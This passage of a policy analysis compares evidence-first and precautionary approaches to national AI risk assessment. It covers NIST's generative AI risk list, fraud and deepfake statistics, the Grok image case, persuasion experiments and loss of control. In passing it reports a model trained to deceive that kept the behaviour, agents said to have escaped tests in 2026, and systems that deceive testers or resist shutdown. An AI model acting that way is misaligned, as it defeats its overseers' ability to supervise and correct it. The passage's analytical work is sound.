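Under the fifth design, an official assessment would cover only harms that already have evidence behind them, and officials would leave out more speculative dangers or pass them to specialists. India's call for evidence of harm within the country is a milder version of the same idea. European developers, by contrast, have to assess loss of control whether or not it has ever hurt anybody.

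An assessor who considers only documented harms can count victims, check whether a safeguard has helped and defend the result in public. Deepfake fraud and fake intimate images easily meet this standard. Loss of control is harder because people disagree about whether it belongs in an ordinary assessment.

### NIST's twelve risks

The clearest official statement of this view is the Generative AI Profile edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. The profile is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI that produces text, images, audio or video.

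The agency limits the profile to risks that already had an empirical evidence base when it was writing. It leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (GAI is generative AI), though it may add risks in later editions. The profile lists 12:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons |
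| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse results for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output |
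| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unjustified aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and large-scale disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, and intimate images without consent |
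| Value chain and component integration | Poorly checked or untraceable data, models and software from suppliers |

Deepfakes fall mainly under two of these. A forged speech or the call in the son's voice falls under information integrity, which also covers influence operations. NIST cites the example of a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly pushed down the stock market. Sexual deepfakes fall under obscene, degrading and abusive content. They disproportionately harm women and sexual minorities, and the websites and apps that make them have grown from niche forums into automated businesses.

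Loss of control has no entry. Human-AI configuration comes closest, because people who trust a system too much may stop supervising it. But none of the 12 definitions covers a system that deceives its testers or resists shutdown.

NIST's public draft of April 2024 included misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems in its definition of human-AI configuration. The draft cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and then couldn't remove the behaviour with standard safety techniques. By July the agency had cut both items from the definition and added the sentence about speculative risks.

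The experiment provided some evidence, but the model had not learned to deceive on its own, so officials could reasonably have found the result too artificial. NIST required less evidence for weapons, however. It kept CBRN on the list even though the research it cited found that language models gave would-be biological attackers little more help than a search engine, and it acknowledged that existing tools lacked some of the feared abilities. NIST probably accepted thin evidence because a weapons attack would be so severe, and the same reasoning would justify listing loss of control.

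The omission has a practical defence. The profile is a manual for individual organisations, and a hospital that buys a chatbot can check it for false answers but can do little about a future system that nobody can control. NIST had also set up a specialist body, the US AI Safety Institute. Leaving the subject to specialists is sensible in a manual but riskier in a national assessment, because ministers may read only the main document.

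The evidence has also changed since the OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026. A new edition of the profile could keep its rule of assessing only harms that already have evidence and still have to discuss agents that escape supervision.

### Why a guessed probability can mislead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for concentrating on known harms. They expect people to stay in control of AI, as with earlier technologies, and to adopt it gradually in work where mistakes could cause serious harm.

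Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning a disaster in which an advanced system acts against the intent of its developer or user. They doubt that such a system would ever be in a position to cause a disaster, because companies try out new technology on minor tasks first. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because somebody had asked it to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

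They also distrust any probability that forecasters give for such a disaster. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

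Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion. The average loss is £100 million a year if its yearly probability is one in 10,000, and £100 billion a year if the probability is one in ten. A finance minister could therefore justify a budget anywhere in that range by choosing which forecast to use.

However, the distinction between speculative and other risks is less firm than it looks. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster AI progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, makes this case in its reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider nuclear war speculative, but forecasts of it vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold in their estimates of the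 yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project adds that nobody is sure whether AI will damage social trust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to give that harm priority.

These are good objections to the label, but the warning about false precision is still valid. Officials can address it by publishing a wide range instead of a single figure, as the UK already does for a widespread IT outage.

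### Preparing without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a bank that holds unusual payments for a day protects its customers from phone scams, whether the caller is a human impostor or a cloned voice. The bank can adopt this measure without first forecasting what next year's AI models will be able to do.

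Many of the measures they recommend should help however AI develops. These include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, more technical expertise in government, and support for the free press. The AI Futures Project expects a far more dangerous technology but also favours incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The two sides disagree about measures that would reduce one danger but might worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to powerful AI, including models that anyone can download, so that defenders have good tools and society doesn't depend on a few companies. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Ministers can't weigh that trade-off if their assessment leaves out one of the dangers.

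Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. When malicious programs first spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report them. During the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at similar risk, and they criticise the US government for doing too little to prepare them.

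The cybersecurity example is encouraging because the victims survived each attack and learned from it, but resilience is less reassuring against a failure too large for anyone to recover from.

### The claims of people harmed today

Writers on present harms also make a moral argument. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video needs help now, and it seems wrong to make her wait while officials study uncontrollable AI systems, whose victims may never exist.

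Some of these writers also doubt the motives behind warnings of catastrophe. An article in The Wire Science asks why the people who build AI and profit from it are leading the call to focus on existential risk. One answer it offers is that warning about a hypothetical threat demands much less of them than dealing with the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint and called for serious discussion of "actual risks".

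The suspicion may be justified in particular cases, but officials can't judge whether a company's warning is true from its motives. University scientists with no product to sell have given the same warning. The argument about present victims is stronger, and it supports strict rules as well as better assessment. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, points out that the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't apply to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

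### When the first serious case may be irreversible

The precautionary reply to the evidence-first view is that a government may not get a second chance after the first serious loss of control.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A simple rule expresses the idea. Examining a risk is worthwhile when

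probability × loss > cost of examining it

assuming that officials could prevent the loss if they understood the danger. Suppose a study costs £1 million. For a possible loss of £10 million, the probability would have to be above 10 per cent to justify the study. For a loss of £1 trillion, anything above one in a million would be enough.

Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could cause seals in the booster rockets to fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. Price concludes that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that decision-makers have to use them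 whenever doing nothing is also a choice.

The AI Futures Project compares the demand for evidence to the early debate about Covid-19. In March 2020, some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The group argues that officials who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety. This is only one example, and plenty of other feared dangers never materialized. Still, governments that had prepared in February 2020 would have lost little if the virus had faded.

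A principle like this could be abused, because if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand money by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject such personal estimates.

It is better to require different amounts of evidence for different decisions. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Listing a danger in a national assessment is more like the doctor's decision, because a false alarm uses some staff time and a modest budget. Banning a model is more like a conviction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because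 of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong argument against a premature ban, but it gives little reason not to study loss of control.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics often claim that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from the harm AI is doing now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

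Participants were split into four groups. One read five news items about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

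The table shows how the existential-threat items changed average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
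| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure in the last four rows is negative, though all of them should be if catastrophe stories distracted people from immediate harms. In May, participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. Participants also consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

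Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, reach a compatible conclusion. They argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, talk of catastrophe is unlikely to draw much public attention away from these issues.

The experiments are good evidence against the distraction claim only as it applies to ordinary people's worries. Budgets and staff involve trade-offs that public concern doesn't. A survey participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a ministry can't spend the same salary on both a fraud investigator and an AI tester. Reading five headlines once is also very different from being lobbied for years.

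Taiwan, China and India all have binding rules on deepfakes, while their measures against loss of control remain largely guidance. Judging roughly from recent legislation, these governments acted on deepfakes despite talk of catastrophe, though they might have done more without it.

It is harder to judge whether spending on future AI harms takes money from present ones. The UK's fund for AI safety research pays for work on a largely future danger. Without the fund, the money might have gone to fraud victims, but it might equally have gone to something unrelated to AI, such as roads. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and that strikingly little is known about how criminals really use AI. This suggests an imbalance in research, but it doesn't prove that work on capabilities displaced work on criminal use. Governments could settle the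 question by publishing their staff numbers and spending on each AI harm over several years.

### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disputes the assumption, usually shared by both sides of this argument, that present harms and existential risks are separate. A "decisive" catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, because emissions that individually do little damage add up to a great deal of it.

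The argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins in one part, spreads to others, and grows as one failure causes more failures or feeds back on itself. Past a critical threshold, a small further shock can change the whole system. Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which are closely linked.

Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and mass surveillance has made citizens afraid to speak freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Such a country has few defences left against a further shock.

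Some invented numbers show why separate assessments could miss the danger. Suppose a country relies on three safeguards when a forged video starts a bank run: people believe official denials, payment systems keep working, and the police find the forgers quickly. Each safeguard fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. But suppose people have stopped trusting official statements, and their panic then overloads both the payment systems and the police. If the second safeguard fails half the time once the first has gone, and the third fails half the time once both have gone, the chance of total failure is

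0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

or one in 40. That is 25 times higher, although an official who tested each safeguard by itself would still find that it failed only one time in ten.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis gives governments another reason to take deepfakes and fraud seriously. But the collapse it describes is as speculative as a takeover by a superintelligent system, since nobody has observed such a collapse and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the critical thresholds lie. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that gradual social damage deserves more attention than a sudden takeover, but think this damage is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. An evidence-first assessment could still include much of Kasirzadeh's argument if officials studied how documented harms worsen one another, rather than only counting them.

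### American practice since June 2026

The US government is no longer waiting for documented harm before it acts on AI. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that, according to the National Law Review, provides for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also provides for classified tests of the models and a procedure for choosing the partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't create a permit requirement.

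Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The National Law Review links the withdrawals to the June order, but the framework was voluntary, and the legal force came from export controls.

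Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay when the order was still a rumour. They considered voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They demand stronger justification for an intervention if it restricts activity because of expected harm, places the burden on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The forced withdrawal seems to meet all three conditions. Officials acted because they feared a danger to national security, the burden fell on the developer rather than any attacker, and the executive branch acted alone.

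Documented attacks soon followed. In July, an AI agent combined several software flaws, carried out a ransomware attack and issued the ransom demand, according to the National Law Review. Investigators also reported that a lone criminal had used AI agents to extort a large company in under 72 hours, in an attack that would once have taken weeks. That month the government announced the Gold Eagle Initiative, through which public bodies and companies will use advanced AI to share information about threats and fixes. The initiative is much closer to the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

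Testing before release can also narrow the gap between the evidence-first and precautionary views. If testers find that a model can break into a copy of a power company's network, officials have evidence of a dangerous ability before anyone is harmed. But the American tests are classified, so outsiders can't judge whether the results justify delaying or withdrawing a model. The government could publish a summary of each result without the technical details, which would let independent experts challenge a weak case for restriction or a careless decision to release.

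## How much harm deepfakes and influence operations have been shown to do

Present harms from AI are less well measured than supporters of an evidence-first assessment usually assume. Banks and police forces have plenty of records of fraud, but those records seldom show whether a criminal used AI, and they can't show what the criminal would have stolen without it. The evidence on sexual deepfakes and influence operations also has gaps.

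### AI's share of fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of the complaints, or about 2 per cent, were related to AI. These involved losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the total.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. The total could therefore include someone who lost money to a fake company promising "AI-powered" trading, even if nobody used AI to deceive him. Undercounting is probably the larger error, because victims who never suspect a cloned voice won't mention one. Investment scams cost $8.6 billion in total, of which $632 million was counted as AI-related. The FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims don't realise how much criminals relied on AI.

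These figures allow a rough range. If criminals used AI only in the cases that mention it, AI's share of reported losses was 4 per cent. If they also used it in every investment scam, the share was 43 per cent (in millions of dollars):

(893 − 632 + 8,649) ÷ 20,877 ≈ 0.43

The upper figure depends on an extreme assumption, but the complaints don't rule it out. The true figure could also be below the lower one, because of cases like the fake trading company.

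Scams in which criminals imitate a relative in trouble account for very little of the money lost to AI-related crime. The FBI puts losses from these "distress" scams at just over $5 million. Older people suffer most from AI-related crime as a whole. Complainants aged 60 or over filed 3,143 AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 each.

British figures are harder to connect with AI. The banking trade body UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) records 4.06 million cases of payment fraud in 2025 and losses of £1.28 billion. When victims make the payment themselves, UK Finance classifies the scam by the story the criminal told, such as a romance or an investment, so a scam using a cloned voice would fall into the same category as one using a human mimic.

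Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police officers fell to £55.5 million, and losses to most other impersonators fell to £36.9 million, both the lowest since 2020. Fraud by criminals posing as a company's chief executive, a standard example of deepfake crime, cost only £5.6 million. But losses reached record highs of £221.5 million for investment scams and £39.2 million for romance scams.

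The fall in impersonation losses is good evidence against the more alarming predictions that cheap voice cloning would set off a wave of such fraud, though it isn't conclusive, because banks were improving their defences at the same time. Checking the payee's name can expose an impostor, but it does little to protect a customer who believes in a fake investment. The record investment losses are compatible with heavy use of AI, which lets scammers hold thousands of different conversations at once. They may also reflect older crimes, since UK Finance records a loss only after somebody confirms the fraud, sometimes years after it began.

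Even an accurate total of losses to AI-assisted fraud would overstate the harm that AI added. Suppose these scams took £10 million from a group of victims, and scammers without AI would have taken £7 million from the same people. AI would then have added £3 million in losses. To estimate that difference, banks would have to identify which scams used AI and compare their success rate with that of other scams.

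### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok case

A sexual deepfake wrongs the person it depicts as soon as somebody makes or shares it, so an assessor doesn't have to show that it changed anyone's mind or cost anyone money. Counting victims is difficult because some don't know the images exist and others are too ashamed or frightened to report them.

Researchers could study images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, unusually easily because it posted them publicly on the social network X. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reports. Such pictures were therefore common among Grok's users that week, but the figures don't measure how many of the people were real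 and had not consented, or what share of any country's women had been targeted.

Complaint counts are much smaller. The FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 include 1,764 about extortion, 763 about harassment or stalking and 214 about crimes against children. Some of these complaints don't involve sexual images, and those about crimes against children can overlap with the other categories. An assessor using only complaints would conclude that the problem was tiny, but might conclude from the Grok sample that it was pervasive.

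Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's announcement that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear that morning. X also has duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content (RPC, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*).

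The British investigation of X has been slow. By mid-October, nine months after it began, Ofcom had gathered extensive evidence but was still deciding whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think so, it will send X a provisional view and let the company respond before making a final decision. During the investigation, Ofcom also set out the limits of how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots, in February, and warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

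By then the company, now called SpaceXAI, had also stopped British users of its separate Grok service from generating pornography, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Reuters had earlier found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

The Grok case shows that one company's decision about what its chatbot will draw could expose a great many people within days, so yearly averages may be a poor guide to the following year. Better data might come from X, which should know how many such images users requested, how many Grok produced and how many people complained. Ofcom has the power to demand this kind of information and could publish anonymous totals.

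### How many people see the material

An influence operation succeeds only if people see its material, some of them change their minds, and the change affects an election, a riot or some other event. Most published figures measure how many people saw the material.

After the December 2025 terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia, a pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake that seemed to show a survivor faking his injuries. It received more than 10 million views, according to *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026). Fabricated war footage appears to have drawn hundreds of millions of views in March 2026, according to *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

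But view counts are a poor measure of how many people believe a fake. One user may watch a clip several times, bots inflate the total, and people who share a fake to debunk it add more views. Those who spread false claims may also be after money rather than political influence. In 2025 a driver rammed a crowd at Liverpool football club's victory parade. Stockwell reports that inauthentic accounts, apparently seeking to earn money from the attention, produced 40 per cent of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker; the rest presumably came from real people.

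There is a better count for the 2026 US midterm elections, though it covers open campaigning rather than covert operations. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI. They cost $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Republicans and their allies sponsored 81 per cent of the ads, and only 27 per cent carried an AI disclaimer. In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the researchers say they rely on press reports, student coders and a firm that tracks spending. They probably miss many ads because disclosure rules vary by state.

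The total also combines very different things. Some advertisers only touched up real footage. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee showed a synthetic James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out posts he had really written, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Another advertisement, which carried a disclaimer, showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". An assessor who entered $137 million as the harm would be recording campaign budgets, and would not distinguish a synthetic reading of Talarico's real posts from El-Sayed's invented laughter.

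### How far a chatbot can shift opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

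On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate 15.9 points, rising to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
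| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to persuade | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Personal tailoring, which many people fear most, helped very little. The method of picking replies matters more for governments because it raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Anyone running an influence operation could therefore use a cheap model far below the EU's threshold for the most capable systems.

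The models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information. In the most persuasive conditions, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made them persuasive, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

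A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the average effect faded at the same rate, a modest change of 3 to 4 points would remain.

Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold such demanding political conversations outside a paid survey, which is the most important limit on their results. Still, participants could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Looking up a candidate differs from debating a chatbot built to persuade, but a company that controlled a popular chatbot would already have an audience. Models are also becoming more persuasive relative to people, as the title of *AI out-persuades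 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) indicates.

Some invented figures show why the size of the audience matters so much. Suppose a race has a million voters, 1 per cent of them talk at length with one candidate's chatbot, and one in 25 of those switches from the other candidate:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 400

The gap between the candidates changes by 800 votes, which would decide only a very close race. If 20 per cent of voters used the chatbot, the gap would change by 16,000 votes. The experiments help estimate how much the chatbot sways the people who use it, though points on an opinion scale don't convert directly into votes. They can't be used to estimate what share of voters would use it.

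### Effects on elections and riots

Researchers have looked for effects on real elections and found little. CETaS, a security research centre at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, studied the 2024 US election. It found automated accounts that imitated voters and fakes that attacked candidates, but no evidence that they measurably affected the result, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*. In elections during 2025, CETaS recorded attempts to lower turnout and to corrupt the information that chatbots draw on. But AI had still mostly confused voters rather than decided outcomes, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

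Disinformation may be more dangerous during crises than during elections, because people want information immediately and officials often have none to give. In February 2026 CETaS published *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a report on AI and disinformation after events such as terrorist attacks. The researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated incident, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a role.

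The first was in Southport, England, where an attacker murdered three girls in July 2024. Stockwell, the report's lead author, says a news site that relied on AI was the first to publish false information about the suspect. Other people used AI to make songs that urged listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with him. Rioters then attacked migrant communities and injured police officers. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of facts about the suspect had left room for misinformation.

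AI clearly contributed material to this crisis, but its effect on the violence is uncertain. A person could have published the same falsehood almost as quickly, and extremists were ready to exploit it. CETaS looked for crises in which AI had played a part, so its 15 cases can't show how much worse AI makes a crisis. Researchers would have to compare them with similar crises in which AI was largely absent.

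Some of the damage was unintentional. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, the chatbot Grok named an innocent person as the confirmed killer. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, it misidentified old footage of a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike. These errors were not influence operations, so an assessor who looked only for hostile campaigns would miss them.

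CETaS wants the government to adopt indicators and severity thresholds that would show when to escalate its response, and to arrange faster data-sharing with AI companies. It also wants chatbots to warn users who ask about an unfolding crisis. The warnings would be easy to add and could start now, but the thresholds are harder because officials first need a way to measure severity. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* finds that no agreed framework exists for measuring the effects of foreign influence operations, which makes it difficult to decide which incidents deserve a response.

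### Have fears about elections outrun the evidence?

Sceptics have a good case. Deepfakes had no measurable effect on the 2024 US result, even though the tools were already widely available. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a set of 59 randomised experiments in which political advertising had small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. In The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, compares many humorous AI advertisements to political cartoons. Such advertisements may even damage the reputation of the people who pay for them. Political strategists told Reuters that the deepfake advertisements seemed to work, but their impressions are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

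But the failure to find an effect is weaker evidence that deepfakes are harmless than it may seem. If deepfakes shifted a national vote by a quarter of a percentage point, researchers would probably miss it, yet a shift that small can decide a close election.

Others reply that sceptics are looking for the wrong effect. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries more that people will come to doubt everything than that they will believe fake advertisements. Voters might dismiss real footage as another deepfake and stop paying attention. This damage would build up over years and wouldn't appear in any single election result.

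Ordinary tests of deception could miss growing distrust of real footage. Suppose people watch ten real clips and ten fakes. At first they accept nine of the real clips and four of the fakes, making five mistakes. A few years later they are more suspicious and accept seven real clips and two fakes. They still make five mistakes, and fewer fakes fool them, but they now reject three real clips instead of one. This would help a politician caught on camera taking a bribe, because more people would dismiss the footage as fake.

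Kreps's worry is plausible, but so far it is mostly a prediction. Trust in politics and the news can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. And no result can count against a claim that harm is slow and hard to detect unless its supporters say in advance what they expect to see. They could predict, for example, that people who see many deepfakes will become less willing to believe real footage than similar people who see few. That result would show that the sceptics are wrong about trust, while finding no difference after several elections would make the worry much less plausible.

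### What an assessor can enter

The UK now lists interference in the democratic process among its national risks, and other governments will have to decide what figures, if any, to attach to similar entries. On present evidence, only some of the boxes can hold a number:

| Harm | What the evidence supports | Data that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud of all kinds | A count: £1.28 billion in the UK in 2025 | Losses that victims never report |
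| AI-assisted fraud | A range: roughly 4 to 43 per cent of losses reported to the FBI | A random sample of cases, checked for AI |
| Sexual deepfakes | A minimum count from complaints | An anonymous national survey, and companies' records of requests |
| AI in political advertising | A count that is probably too low | Compulsory disclosure by sponsors |
| Persuasion by chatbots | A range in experiments: about 9 to 16 points at first | Trials with voters who choose to take part |
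| Effect on an election or riot | A scenario | Records of who saw what, with a comparison group |
| Loss of public trust | A scenario | Yearly tests with real and fake clips |

The fraud figure would be the easiest to improve. Investigators could examine 1,000 randomly chosen cases, including the messages and any recordings. If they found signs of AI in 300, the estimated share would be 30 per cent, with a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way. They would still miss some well-made fakes, but the estimate would be far more useful than the present range. The FBI and UK Finance could each do this every year.

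A survey could ask people whether anyone has made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, and whether they reported it. Answers to the second question would let officials estimate how many victims there are for each complaint. Companies' records would cover victims who never found out that the deepfakes existed.

Measuring the harm from influence operations requires the most cooperation from platforms. CETaS has called for a legal requirement for social media companies to share data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Researchers could then compare similar voters who did and didn't see a particular fake. A campaign could provide even better evidence by showing its AI advertisements only in randomly chosen districts and comparing the votes there with those elsewhere. Until someone does such a study, an assessor should describe a specific scenario, such as a forged video of a candidate on the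 eve of a close vote, and give its probability as a wide range.

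## How far loss of control has moved from theory to evidence

Developers have detailed records of what their agents did in the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, so nobody doubts that AI was involved, but the known damage was small. In fraud cases, by contrast, investigators usually know how much money the victims lost but not whether the criminals used AI. People disagree about how much the 2026 incidents reveal about a possible catastrophe, and therefore about whether loss of control is still a speculative risk.

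### Definitions and degrees

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on its second edition, according to Inside Privacy. Like the House of Lords Library, the report distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising a system properly, from active loss of control, in which the system undermines supervision. The active kind requires a system that can undermine supervision and tends to do so.

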